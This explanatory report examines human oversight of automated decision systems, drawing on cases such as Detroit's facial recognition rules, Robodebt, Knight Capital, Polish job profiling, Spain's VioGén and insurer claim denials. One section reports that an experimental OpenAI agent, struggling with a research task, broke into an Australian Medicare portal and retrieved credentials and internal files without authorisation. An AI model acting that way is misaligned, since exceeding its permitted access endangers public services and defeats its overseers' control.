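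| Accept requests from another police agency | The agency follows the policy; otherwise Detroit must suspend its requests | Detroit police |

The rule on arrests closes the gap in the 2019 policy, since a match and a lineup together are never enough for an arrest. The investigator's form lists types of further evidence, such as a DNA match, a fingerprint hit or phone records. The rules also make lineups less suggestive. The officer who shows the photos must not know which person is the suspect, and the lineup may not include the photo that the software found.

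Examiners must record anything that makes the image less reliable, such as poor light or a partly covered face. They must also record how many other photos of the same person are in the database. If the database holds several and the software returned only one, the examiner has a reason to doubt the match.

The form accepts "witness statements" and has blank spaces for other evidence, so the two commanding officers still have to judge what is reliable. The conditions cover searches, leads and arrests, but none sets an error rate at which Detroit must withdraw the software. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and officers who break the facial recognition policy face dismissal.

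Detroit police now rarely use the technology. BridgeDetroit reports that they ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, and that only one of the nine produced a lead. The department attributes the decline to the new rules. The decline probably reduces wrongful arrests, but it doesn't show that officers have become better at recognising false matches. The department has no figures on how often the technology has led to an arrest or conviction, so nobody can say how many useful leads the department has lost by searching less.

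The settlement also required an audit of past arrests and warrants that followed a facial recognition lead. If police had relied on a lead alone, or on a lead and a lineup, they had to notify the prosecutor. In spring 2026 the department said it had finished the audit, but it could not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

### Practice elsewhere

Many other departments still act on weaker evidence. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined 23 police departments with detailed records of their facial recognition use. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. The national share could be higher or lower, because most American departments don't have to disclose that they use the technology, and the Post could assess only those that shared enough detail.

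Under St. Louis police policy, facial recognition results "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". A detective investigating an assault on a security guard searched with an image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask, and the results included Christopher Gatlin. The guard had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. When police showed him six photos, he first pointed to another man, and a detective steered him towards Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge later threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2024. The lead detective said in court that he did not consider this a reliable way to identify a suspect.

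Even a correct match may not justify an arrest. The Washington Post describes how Miami police used facial recognition to identify Jason Vernau from a bank video that supposedly showed a man cashing a fraudulent $36,000 check. Vernau was the man in the video, but he had been cashing a legitimate $1,500 check, and the bank had sent the wrong clip. Police could have discovered the mistake by checking the time of the transaction, but not by comparing faces, which is why rules like Detroit's require evidence about the crime itself.

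By spring 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 14 publicly known wrongful arrests, up from the eight that the newspaper had found. In June, Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, sued over his arrest on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that police let an error-prone system "stand in for an investigation". Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes another Florida case, in which the Jacksonville sheriff's officers botched an investigation that led to an innocent man's arrest.

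In Florence, Kentucky, where police had made four arrests without independent corroboration, the local prosecutor opposed stricter rules, telling the newspaper, "We have to allow officers to use common sense and available methods." One of the four people pleaded guilty, so an uncorroborated match can be right. But "common sense" is much the same rule as "intervene when necessary", and a detective who already believes the match will see little reason to look for evidence against it.

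In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit over an arrest by the same department. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a Florence detective who allegedly identified him as a check fraud suspect from a match alone. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank at the time. According to his complaint, department policy already treated matches only as leads. The detective denies wrongdoing. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling is an early one and doesn't settle how much corroboration is enough, but it means that a detective who ignores the lead-only rule may be personally liable.

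## What happens after someone raises a warning?

Even with a clear intervention threshold, rejecting the flag against the seasonal worker doesn't repair the software. The escalation path has to carry the officer's warning to someone who can act on the fault and bring back an answer, which takes four steps:

1. Someone records the signal, or software records it automatically.
2. The record reaches a named person who has the power to act on it.
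3. That person decides what to do by a deadline.
4. The decision and the reasons for it go back to whoever raised the warning.

The council could fail at any of these without anyone behaving badly. If the officer's screen has a "reject" button but no space for a reason, the office will know how many flags its staff rejected but not why. A written report may go to a shared inbox that everyone thinks somebody else reads, or to a manager who has no authority to suspend the software and doesn't know who does.

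A manager who does have the authority may reply that the matter is under review and do nothing more. Suppose the software wrongly flags 15 seasonal workers a week and officers catch 60% of these errors. If the report waits ten weeks for a decision, 60 people lose a payment. The council could limit this by setting a default. For instance, the software could stop scoring people with irregular incomes if nobody has decided within five working days, so that any further delay is a problem for the manager rather than the claimants.

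The last step, replying to the officer who raised the warning, is easy to skip, especially when someone has already fixed the fault. But an officer who hears nothing can't tell whether to keep rejecting such flags, and can't correct a manager who has misunderstood the report. After two or three unanswered reports, many people would stop writing them, and staff who fear reprisal may never write one at all. Few laws require any of these steps, although the EDPS covers escalation in its checklist of oversight measures.

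### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which paid out benefits, had designed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023.

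The scheme relied on income averaging. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, because their entitlement for each fortnight depended on what they earned in it. The tax office held only yearly figures, so the department's system divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported.

This gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. But suppose a person earned A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and then earned nothing while claiming benefits for the other half. The yearly income is A$20,800, which averages A$800 a fortnight. The person truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but appears to have hidden A$800 in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$10,400 in total.

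Robodebt is useful here because people understood its fault and pointed it out for years. It involved no machine learning, only a fixed rule that anyone could check with a calculator, so it can't show how hard it is to spot an error in a complex model.

Before Robodebt, the department sometimes averaged incomes, but an officer normally looked at the case and could ask the employer for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to recipients and asked them to explain the discrepancy, usually online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were several years old, the system could average their income and raise a debt without an officer checking it. The Commission found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm.

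Lawyers objected before the robodebt scheme began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked for legal advice and learned in writing in November 2014 that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that the Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was building the system.

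In January 2015 the Department of Human Services sent its minister a brief warning that the law might need to change. But the proposal that later went to the cabinet said no new legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. Ministers who read only that proposal would have had no reason to ask whether averaging was legal.

Staff also raised practical objections. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing. Other public servants, who remained anonymous in the Commission's report, said they felt silenced when they voiced concerns, and some left the public service.

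Once the debts began to arrive, people appealed to a tribunal, which ruled against income averaging many times. Like an override, each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The department did not appeal, so the question never reached the tribunal's higher level, where decisions are public. Several oversight agencies also held inquiries, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out, but the scheme continued.

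In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The department never asked the firm to finalise the advice and did not act on it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, reached the same conclusion. The government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone that November, with a test case before the Federal Court and five years after the first legal warning.

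By then the government had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021. The government reduced the averaged debts to zero in 2020, and the prime minister apologised, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission.

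A better procedure, such as a rule that legal advice on a shared project must go to every department involved, might have saved the 2014 advice. It is less clear that procedure would have helped later. Holmes wrote in the preface, published in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that public servants had gone to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings, and that there had been dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. An escalation path can't do much if the person at the end already knows about the fault and wants the system to keep running. Such a warning has to reach somebody independent who can force a change. The tribunal was independent, but it could only change one debt at a time.

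### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. Nobody at the company tried to hide the fault. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US financial regulator, describes what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The software was conventional automation, not machine learning.

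In the last days of July, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code for "Power Peg", a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders that worked normally on the other seven servers would start the abandoned feature on the eighth. A change Knight had made in 2005 and never tested also meant that Power Peg no longer stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares.

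Knight's own systems produced a warning well before any of this did damage. Some early orders caused an internal system to send 97 automatic emails to a group of employees between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30. The emails mentioned the order router and the error "Power Peg disabled".

Nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and recipients generally did not read them when they arrived. It's hard to blame any one recipient, because the emails went to a group and no procedure made one person responsible for opening them. They also named a feature that had been out of use for nine years, so even a conscientious employee might have taken "disabled" as good news. The SEC calls the emails a "potential opportunity" to fix the problem before the market opened. That seems about right, since a reader would still have had to connect the message to the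 missing code in under an hour and a half.

Soon after trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits or alert anyone when a position exceeded one, so the person watching had to know the figure. The account also collected trades from several sources, which made it hard to work out where the trades behind this position were coming from.

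People at Knight now knew that something was badly wrong, but the firm had no procedures for responding to a serious incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team left the system trading while they looked for the cause. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made matters worse because those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

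By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC's press release (2013).

Knight would probably have lost less if it had given staff a simple rule for when to intervene, such as disconnecting the router whenever that account went over its limit and nobody could explain why within two minutes. Staff would sometimes have stopped a healthy system and annoyed customers, but they could have acted without first understanding the fault. The SEC also faults Knight for having no automatic control that blocked new orders when the firm's total exposure passed a set amount. Because Knight was losing $10 million a minute, such a control would have been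 safer than relying on anyone's judgment.

Knight could also have learned from an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of its trading desks went on using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but its response did not extend beyond the desk that had made the mistake, and it did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

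### The Medicare portal breach

A more recent failure involved delays at two organisations. In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, first heard about it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline below from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

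| Date in Australia | Event | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | Nobody had noticed |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public | Still only OpenAI, because nobody had opened the email |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in a daily check of the inbox | The cybersecurity team |
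| 14 September | The team begins to test whether the report is valid, and its manager alerts other executives | The agency's technology executives |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | The same people, and soon the national cyber agency |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | Central government |
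| By 24 September | The prime minister publicly criticises OpenAI | The public |

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when it happened. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he was extremely concerned and thought OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach.

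The news took 92 days to get from the portal to the prime minister's office. Nobody seems to have known about it for the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it sent the email, and the government took nine more days to pass the news to the prime minister's office.

OpenAI gave its account on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it apologised for the breach and for its response. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of this account. OpenAI says the agent was an experimental model that it never meant to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised. It retrieved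 internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed old training and testing activity after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review covered billions of runs and also found activity on three other Australian government sites, though OpenAI says its models did not access individuals' records on any of them. OpenAI already had records of what the model had done in June, but nobody had looked at the relevant ones before the review. Knight's staff had similarly failed to read the emails they had.

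OpenAI also said it had then waited because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). A hasty report can mislead its recipients, but this one was incomplete despite the wait. The email of 10 September said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, while the statement 18 days later said that the model had retrieved some. An earlier message marked as provisional would have given Services Australia more time to protect itself and made the later correction less awkward.

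OpenAI also chose a poor route, using an inbox for tips from the public to disclose that its own system had broken into a government service. Such an inbox is reasonable for a hobbyist reporting a weakness in a website, but it is a strange choice for one of the world's largest AI companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company conceded it had handled the incident badly when Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October.

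The email also said it was about a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff treated it as one. Once they had opened it, they handled the vulnerability fairly well, testing the report, beginning to secure the portal and working on it overnight. But someone also had to decide what the government should do when a company's AI breaks into a public service, and the cybersecurity team could not make that decision. Bot Mutiny, relaying reporting by the Guardian, says the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after OpenAI's email had offered a briefing.

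The Australian prime minister's department reached a similar view in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The review also finds that the government had good, tested processes for malicious cyberattacks, but they were not designed to identify something this unusual. Officials weren't sure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

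The direct harm seems to have been small, and the review says the incident mattered more for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. OpenAI says it has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring, which should help it notice such a breach sooner. The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the government accepted this and the other 17 recommendations in November, but the review doesn't create a reporting duty or set a start date for one.

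### What a reporting deadline adds

Two American states have set such deadlines for developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours.

A legal deadline makes it harder for a company to keep delaying a report while it investigates. Somebody has to decide by a certain date whether to report, and a regulator can prove that the company missed the deadline. A deadline also helps an employee who wants to report early but has a cautious manager, because the employee can point to the law. However, early reports contain more mistakes. The GDPR deals with this by requiring notice of personal data breaches within 72 hours where feasible and letting organisations supply the details in stages.

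If Australia had had a similar rule and had counted OpenAI's time from 12 August, a 15-day limit would have brought the company's report forward by two weeks, to 27 August, and a 72-hour limit by 26 days, to 15 August. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, so even the stricter one would have removed less than a third of the 83 days between the breach and the email.

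California's reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and New York's runs from when the developer determines that one occurred, according to the governor's office. Such a deadline starts only once someone recognises an incident, so it has no effect on a company that isn't looking for one. It may even give a company a reason to look less closely, or to take a long time deciding whether something odd counts as an incident.

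Laws that require companies to report AI incidents can define those incidents narrowly. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI found the Medicare breach, but the law's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. On OpenAI's account, the breach probably didn't qualify. Even if it had, the law would have required OpenAI to tell California, but not Services Australia.

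An organisation can close part of this gap with an internal deadline that starts when a signal arrives, rather than when somebody recognises it as an incident. The council might require a named manager to read every report about the software within one working day and to decide within five whether it describes a fault. If the manager had not decided by then, the council would assume that it does. A rule like this would have suited the Medicare inbox, where the email waited almost 36 hours for its first reader. It would not have shortened the 54 days at OpenAI, because no one had yet found the breach in the company's records and reported it.

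The right deadline for responding to a warning depends on how fast the harm grows. Five working days might be acceptable for a benefits office that has paused the doubtful flags in the meantime. Knight had about an hour and a half between the first email and the opening of the market. After that, it lost roughly $12 million, the amount of its SEC penalty, every 70 seconds.

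## What do workload, targets and fear of reprisal do to oversight?

A deadline for answering a warning is useful only if somebody had time to notice the fault. Suppose the benefits officer has six hours to review 400 flagged files, or 54 seconds for each. A real check requires finding the payslip and comparing it with the tax record. If that takes six minutes, the officer can check only 60 files, or 15%.

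Skill can't make up for the shortage of time. If 5% of the flags are wrong, the 400 files contain 20 mistakes, and 60 files picked at random contain about three. An officer who never misses an error during a full check would still let the other 17 through, except any that are obvious at a glance. An officer who catches 60% of errors would find about two of the three. The office could do better by choosing the 60 most doubtful files, but fully checking all 400 would take 40 hours of work a day, or nearly seven officers.

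Ben Green, who surveyed the 41 oversight policies, likewise told the Financial Times that human reviewers have many cases to get through on tight schedules, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

### Pressures that more time would not remove

Lack of time keeps reviewers from seeing the evidence. Even with enough time, a reviewer may let a wrong output stand to meet a target, to avoid a penalty, or because the system has gone a long time without a visible error.

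A target can directly reward officers for agreeing with the system. If a manager wants officers to reject no more than 3% of flags, an officer with 400 files can reject at most 12. If 20 of the flags are wrong, eight people lose their payments even if the officer identifies every mistake. Productivity targets have a similar effect when agreeing is quicker than disagreeing. If confirming a flag takes one click but rejecting it requires a five-minute report, each rejection uses up the time allotted to more than five files.

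Reviewers who could be penalised for a wrong override want more evidence before they override. The EDPS notes that operators may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. A council that worries most about wrongly stopped payments might want officers to reject any flag with more than a 9% chance of being wrong. But suppose a wrong rejection would hurt an officer's career three times as much as a wrong confirmation. Under the rule for unequal costs, an officer protecting their career would reject a flag only if it had more than a 75% chance of being wrong, so they would confirm one that was as likely to be wrong as right.

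Oversight can also weaken after a long run in which nothing seems to go wrong. The Uber operator in Tempe, for example, had travelled the same route many times before the crash. A reviewer can experience such a run even when the system makes many mistakes, because an officer who never hears what happened to claimants will not learn which confirmations were wrong. The same thing may be happening with newer AI systems. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 14 expert interviews, reports that operators review the work of AI agents less critically as the agents prove useful.

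### Experiments on workload and rare errors

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, though it appeared to make the effect more severe.

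That result doesn't contradict the arithmetic. The hurried pathologists had less time to think but could still see the whole image, whereas an officer with 54 seconds may never open the payslip.

People seem to monitor automation much less well when they have other work to do. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people watch an automated system for failures in a simplified flight simulator while they also steered and managed fuel. Participants missed many more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures well. This suggests that inattention to automation is partly a way of coping with a full workload, since people direct their attention to where they think it is needed most.

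Rare errors are also harder to find, even when people have no AI to rely on. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage for weapons. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The task was artificial, and reading a case file is not a visual search. But if something similar happens in an office, reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors simply because improved software makes fewer of them.

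### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three groups. The tool, described in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from data the job centre already held, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. People in the middle group could apply for the widest range of help. Those in the third group, about a third of the total, could get none of the regular programmes, and job centres seldom ran the special ones intended for them.

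Counsellors could change the tool's result, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases. They had to type a justification for changing the result but not for accepting it. The software also warned them that it recorded every change, and the ministry could then examine those changes.

The counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. At one short-staffed office, employees processed 60 to 70 people a day in interviews of about seven minutes, which would take one person seven to eight hours without breaks or written justifications. Nationally, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014. In 2015, 69% of interviews took no more than four minutes, which leaves at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions.

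AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that job centre counsellors rarely changed a profiling result, mainly because they lacked time, but also because they feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. It also reports that 44% of local job centres told the government that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. Their counsellors still let more than 99% of its results stand, so accepting a score can't have meant approving of the tool.

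In its training materials, the ministry told counsellors that they could override the tool's result when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers. Counsellors who followed this advice would look for unemployed people gaming the questions rather than for mistakes in the scoring.

Counsellors had much more influence over the results than the figure of 0.58% implies. Almost half (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, and all of them shaped the score before the tool calculated it by deciding how to explain a question, whether to ask it, and which fixed answer came closest to what the person had said. For example, the list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, and one counsellor described recording "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was the lack of an address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person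 ended up in the third group whatever the score.

*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a later study, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it. These workarounds involved human judgment, but they were poor oversight. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal against the result, and the ministry could not learn from a correction that looked like an ordinary answer. In the homeless person's case, the counsellor's judgment might also have needed correcting.

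The job centres also had a financial target. Agencies with better results received extra money, which they could pay to staff as bonuses. One manager described telling employees to "pick raisins", meaning offer training to people who would probably find work anyway. The target gave counsellors little reason to argue for someone the tool had placed in the third group, although it didn't directly reward agreement with the tool.

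*How Context Matters*, a more recent study of the same algorithm, criticises earlier research for focusing on the limits of human thinking. It finds that policy, the organisation, professional factors and the technology shaped how well staff could oversee the algorithm. Training counsellors to distrust software would have addressed only a small part of the problem.

The government decided to abolish the system after a court ruling, not because of anything these overseers did. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, rather than the government, should have set out what data the system used.

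### Scoring the risk of domestic violence in Spain

Spanish police face a similar choice, but the stakes are much higher. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer answers 35 questions and the VioGén system calculates the risk that the man will attack her again. The score determines how much protection she gets. Women with low scores mainly receive follow-up calls, while those with high scores get regular patrols, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

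Officials told the newspaper that police accept the score about 95% of the time. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditor Eticas, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* each attribute the same figure to a 2014 study. The officials may have had newer data, but they could equally have been repeating a decade-old finding.

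Even if the 95% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how often officers agreed with the system. Eticas explains that officers could raise a score but never lower it. An officer who thought a score was too high had to leave it unchanged, and the case would be counted in the 95%. The restriction is sensible in one way, because it prevents a sceptical officer from taking away a woman's protection. But it means the override rate can show only how often police thought the system had underestimated the danger and acted on that belief.

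Workload is the best-supported explanation for their reluctance. One police union told the newspaper that officers in many provinces are overwhelmed, and in some places a single officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the score more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. Eticas had no data of its own on this because the ministry never gave it access to the system's records, and The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that the audit relied on the limited data available.

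Raising a score would also create more work. Under the rules Eticas describes, police had to reassess a low-risk case every 60 days and a high-risk case within seven. An officer who moved a woman from low to high risk committed colleagues to reviewing her case more than eight times as often, in addition to the patrols. None of these sources shows that the extra work deterred anyone from raising a score, but it gives an overstretched unit a reason to hope the score is right.

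Lobna Hemid's case shows how much a quick assessment can miss. She reported her husband in January 2022 after he beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the score, and seven weeks later he killed her. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, said the police had never interviewed them. The police noted in a report that she was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. An officer with more time might have learned enough to answer VioGén's questions differently or to raise the score.

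Giving reviewers more time doesn't always make oversight work. In 2016, police near Seville interviewed Stefany González Escarraman for about five hours, and the risk-assessment system VioGén still rated her risk as negligible. A judge, who should have checked the police assessment independently, refused her a restraining order, citing that rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the danger properly.

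The New York Times found risk scores for 98 women in judicial reports on killings between 2010 and 2022. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56%, as being at negligible or low risk. The same two ratings covered 83% of all active cases in 2024. If the scores were worthless, about 83% of the women killed would have had one of those ratings, so the system does seem to distinguish between more and less dangerous cases, although the two figures cover different periods. The Interior Ministry objects that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. The figures also don't show how many of the 55 scores an officer had good reason to raise.

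The ministry also credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville who has studied the system, told the newspaper that its effectiveness remains unclear. Many other things changed in those years, and there was no comparison group of women whom the police assessed without it.

Spain has since replaced the system. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) introduced VioGén-2 from 30 June 2025 and required data protection training for staff with access to it. According to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*, the new model removes the lowest risk level.

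In March 2026, Madrid's regional government asked the national government to review VioGén-2's protocols, because police had rated three of the last four women murdered in the region as low risk (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Four cases are too few to show whether VioGén-2 is better or worse than the old system. VioGén-2 also abolished the bottom risk category, which may move many women into "low" and would make that rating more common among victims even if the predictions had not changed.

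### Why a low override rate does not prove neglect

The Polish figure could describe reviewers who catch every mistake or reviewers who miss nine in ten. Suppose reviewers never reject a correct result. If a tool is wrong 0.58% of the time and they catch every mistake, they will change 0.58% of its outputs. They will change the same share if the tool is wrong 5.8% of the time and they catch a tenth of its mistakes.

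An override rate counts only one kind of disagreement. Polish counsellors could influence a result without overriding it, by choosing the answers, and Spanish police could not record that a score was too high. The rate therefore depends on what the software allows people to do and how much effort or risk that involves.

To find out whether reviewers are neglecting their work, an organisation needs to investigate a sample of the outputs they accepted and count how many were wrong. Knowing how long reviewers spent on each case and whether they opened the evidence also helps. A rate of 0.58% looks much worse after a four-minute interview than it would after an hour of careful investigation.

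A low override rate is still a reason to investigate. The EDPS recommends that when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations treat the system as if it were autonomous and design its safeguards accordingly. This seems a sensible precaution because nobody has to prove that the reviewers were careless.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In American health insurance, the disputes are about whether company doctors and other staff exercised any independent judgment. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, written for the news organisation ProPublica, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) examined PxDx, a system that compared the test or procedure on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two didn't match, a company doctor had to sign the denial.

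Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. The denials took about 100 hours in total. They would have taken 4,500 hours at 54 seconds per case, or 30,000 hours at six minutes per case.

An average of 1.2 seconds is too short for anyone to read a patient's file, and it fits the doctor's description of signing denials in batches. It doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because a simple mismatch of codes can be a good reason not to pay. But if the law or the insurance policy requires a doctor to judge whether treatment was medically necessary, a correct denial doesn't prove that a doctor made that judgment.

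Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that helped it pay for routine, low-cost procedures more quickly, not AI. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. That reply addresses medical harm better than financial harm, because a patient may still have to pay the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The judge assessed whether their complaint was legally adequate and did not decide whether Cigna had done what they alleged.

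### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, is mainly about targets. Its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection, down from an earlier target of 3%.

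For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an employee's average instead, the employee could let one patient stay longer but would have to shorten other patients' stays to compensate. Either way, staff who met the target could hardly use what they knew about a patient to correct the algorithm, even if they had unlimited time to review each case.

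The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth that month in federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the company used nH Predict to override doctors' judgments, and that it disciplined and fired employees who departed from the tool's projections. They also alleged that the tool had an error rate of more than 90%, because patients who appealed a denial won about nine times in ten.

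The 90% success rate on appeal is weak evidence of how many denials were wrong because, by the plaintiffs' own account, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of every 100,000 patients denied, about 200 would appeal and about 180 would win, leaving 99,800 whose denials were never appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. But many people who were too ill to appeal may also have had good cases.

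UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and says coverage decisions follow the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. It says the lawsuit has no merit.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court could consider whether the company had kept that promise. As in the Cigna case, the ruling did not establish that the allegations were true.

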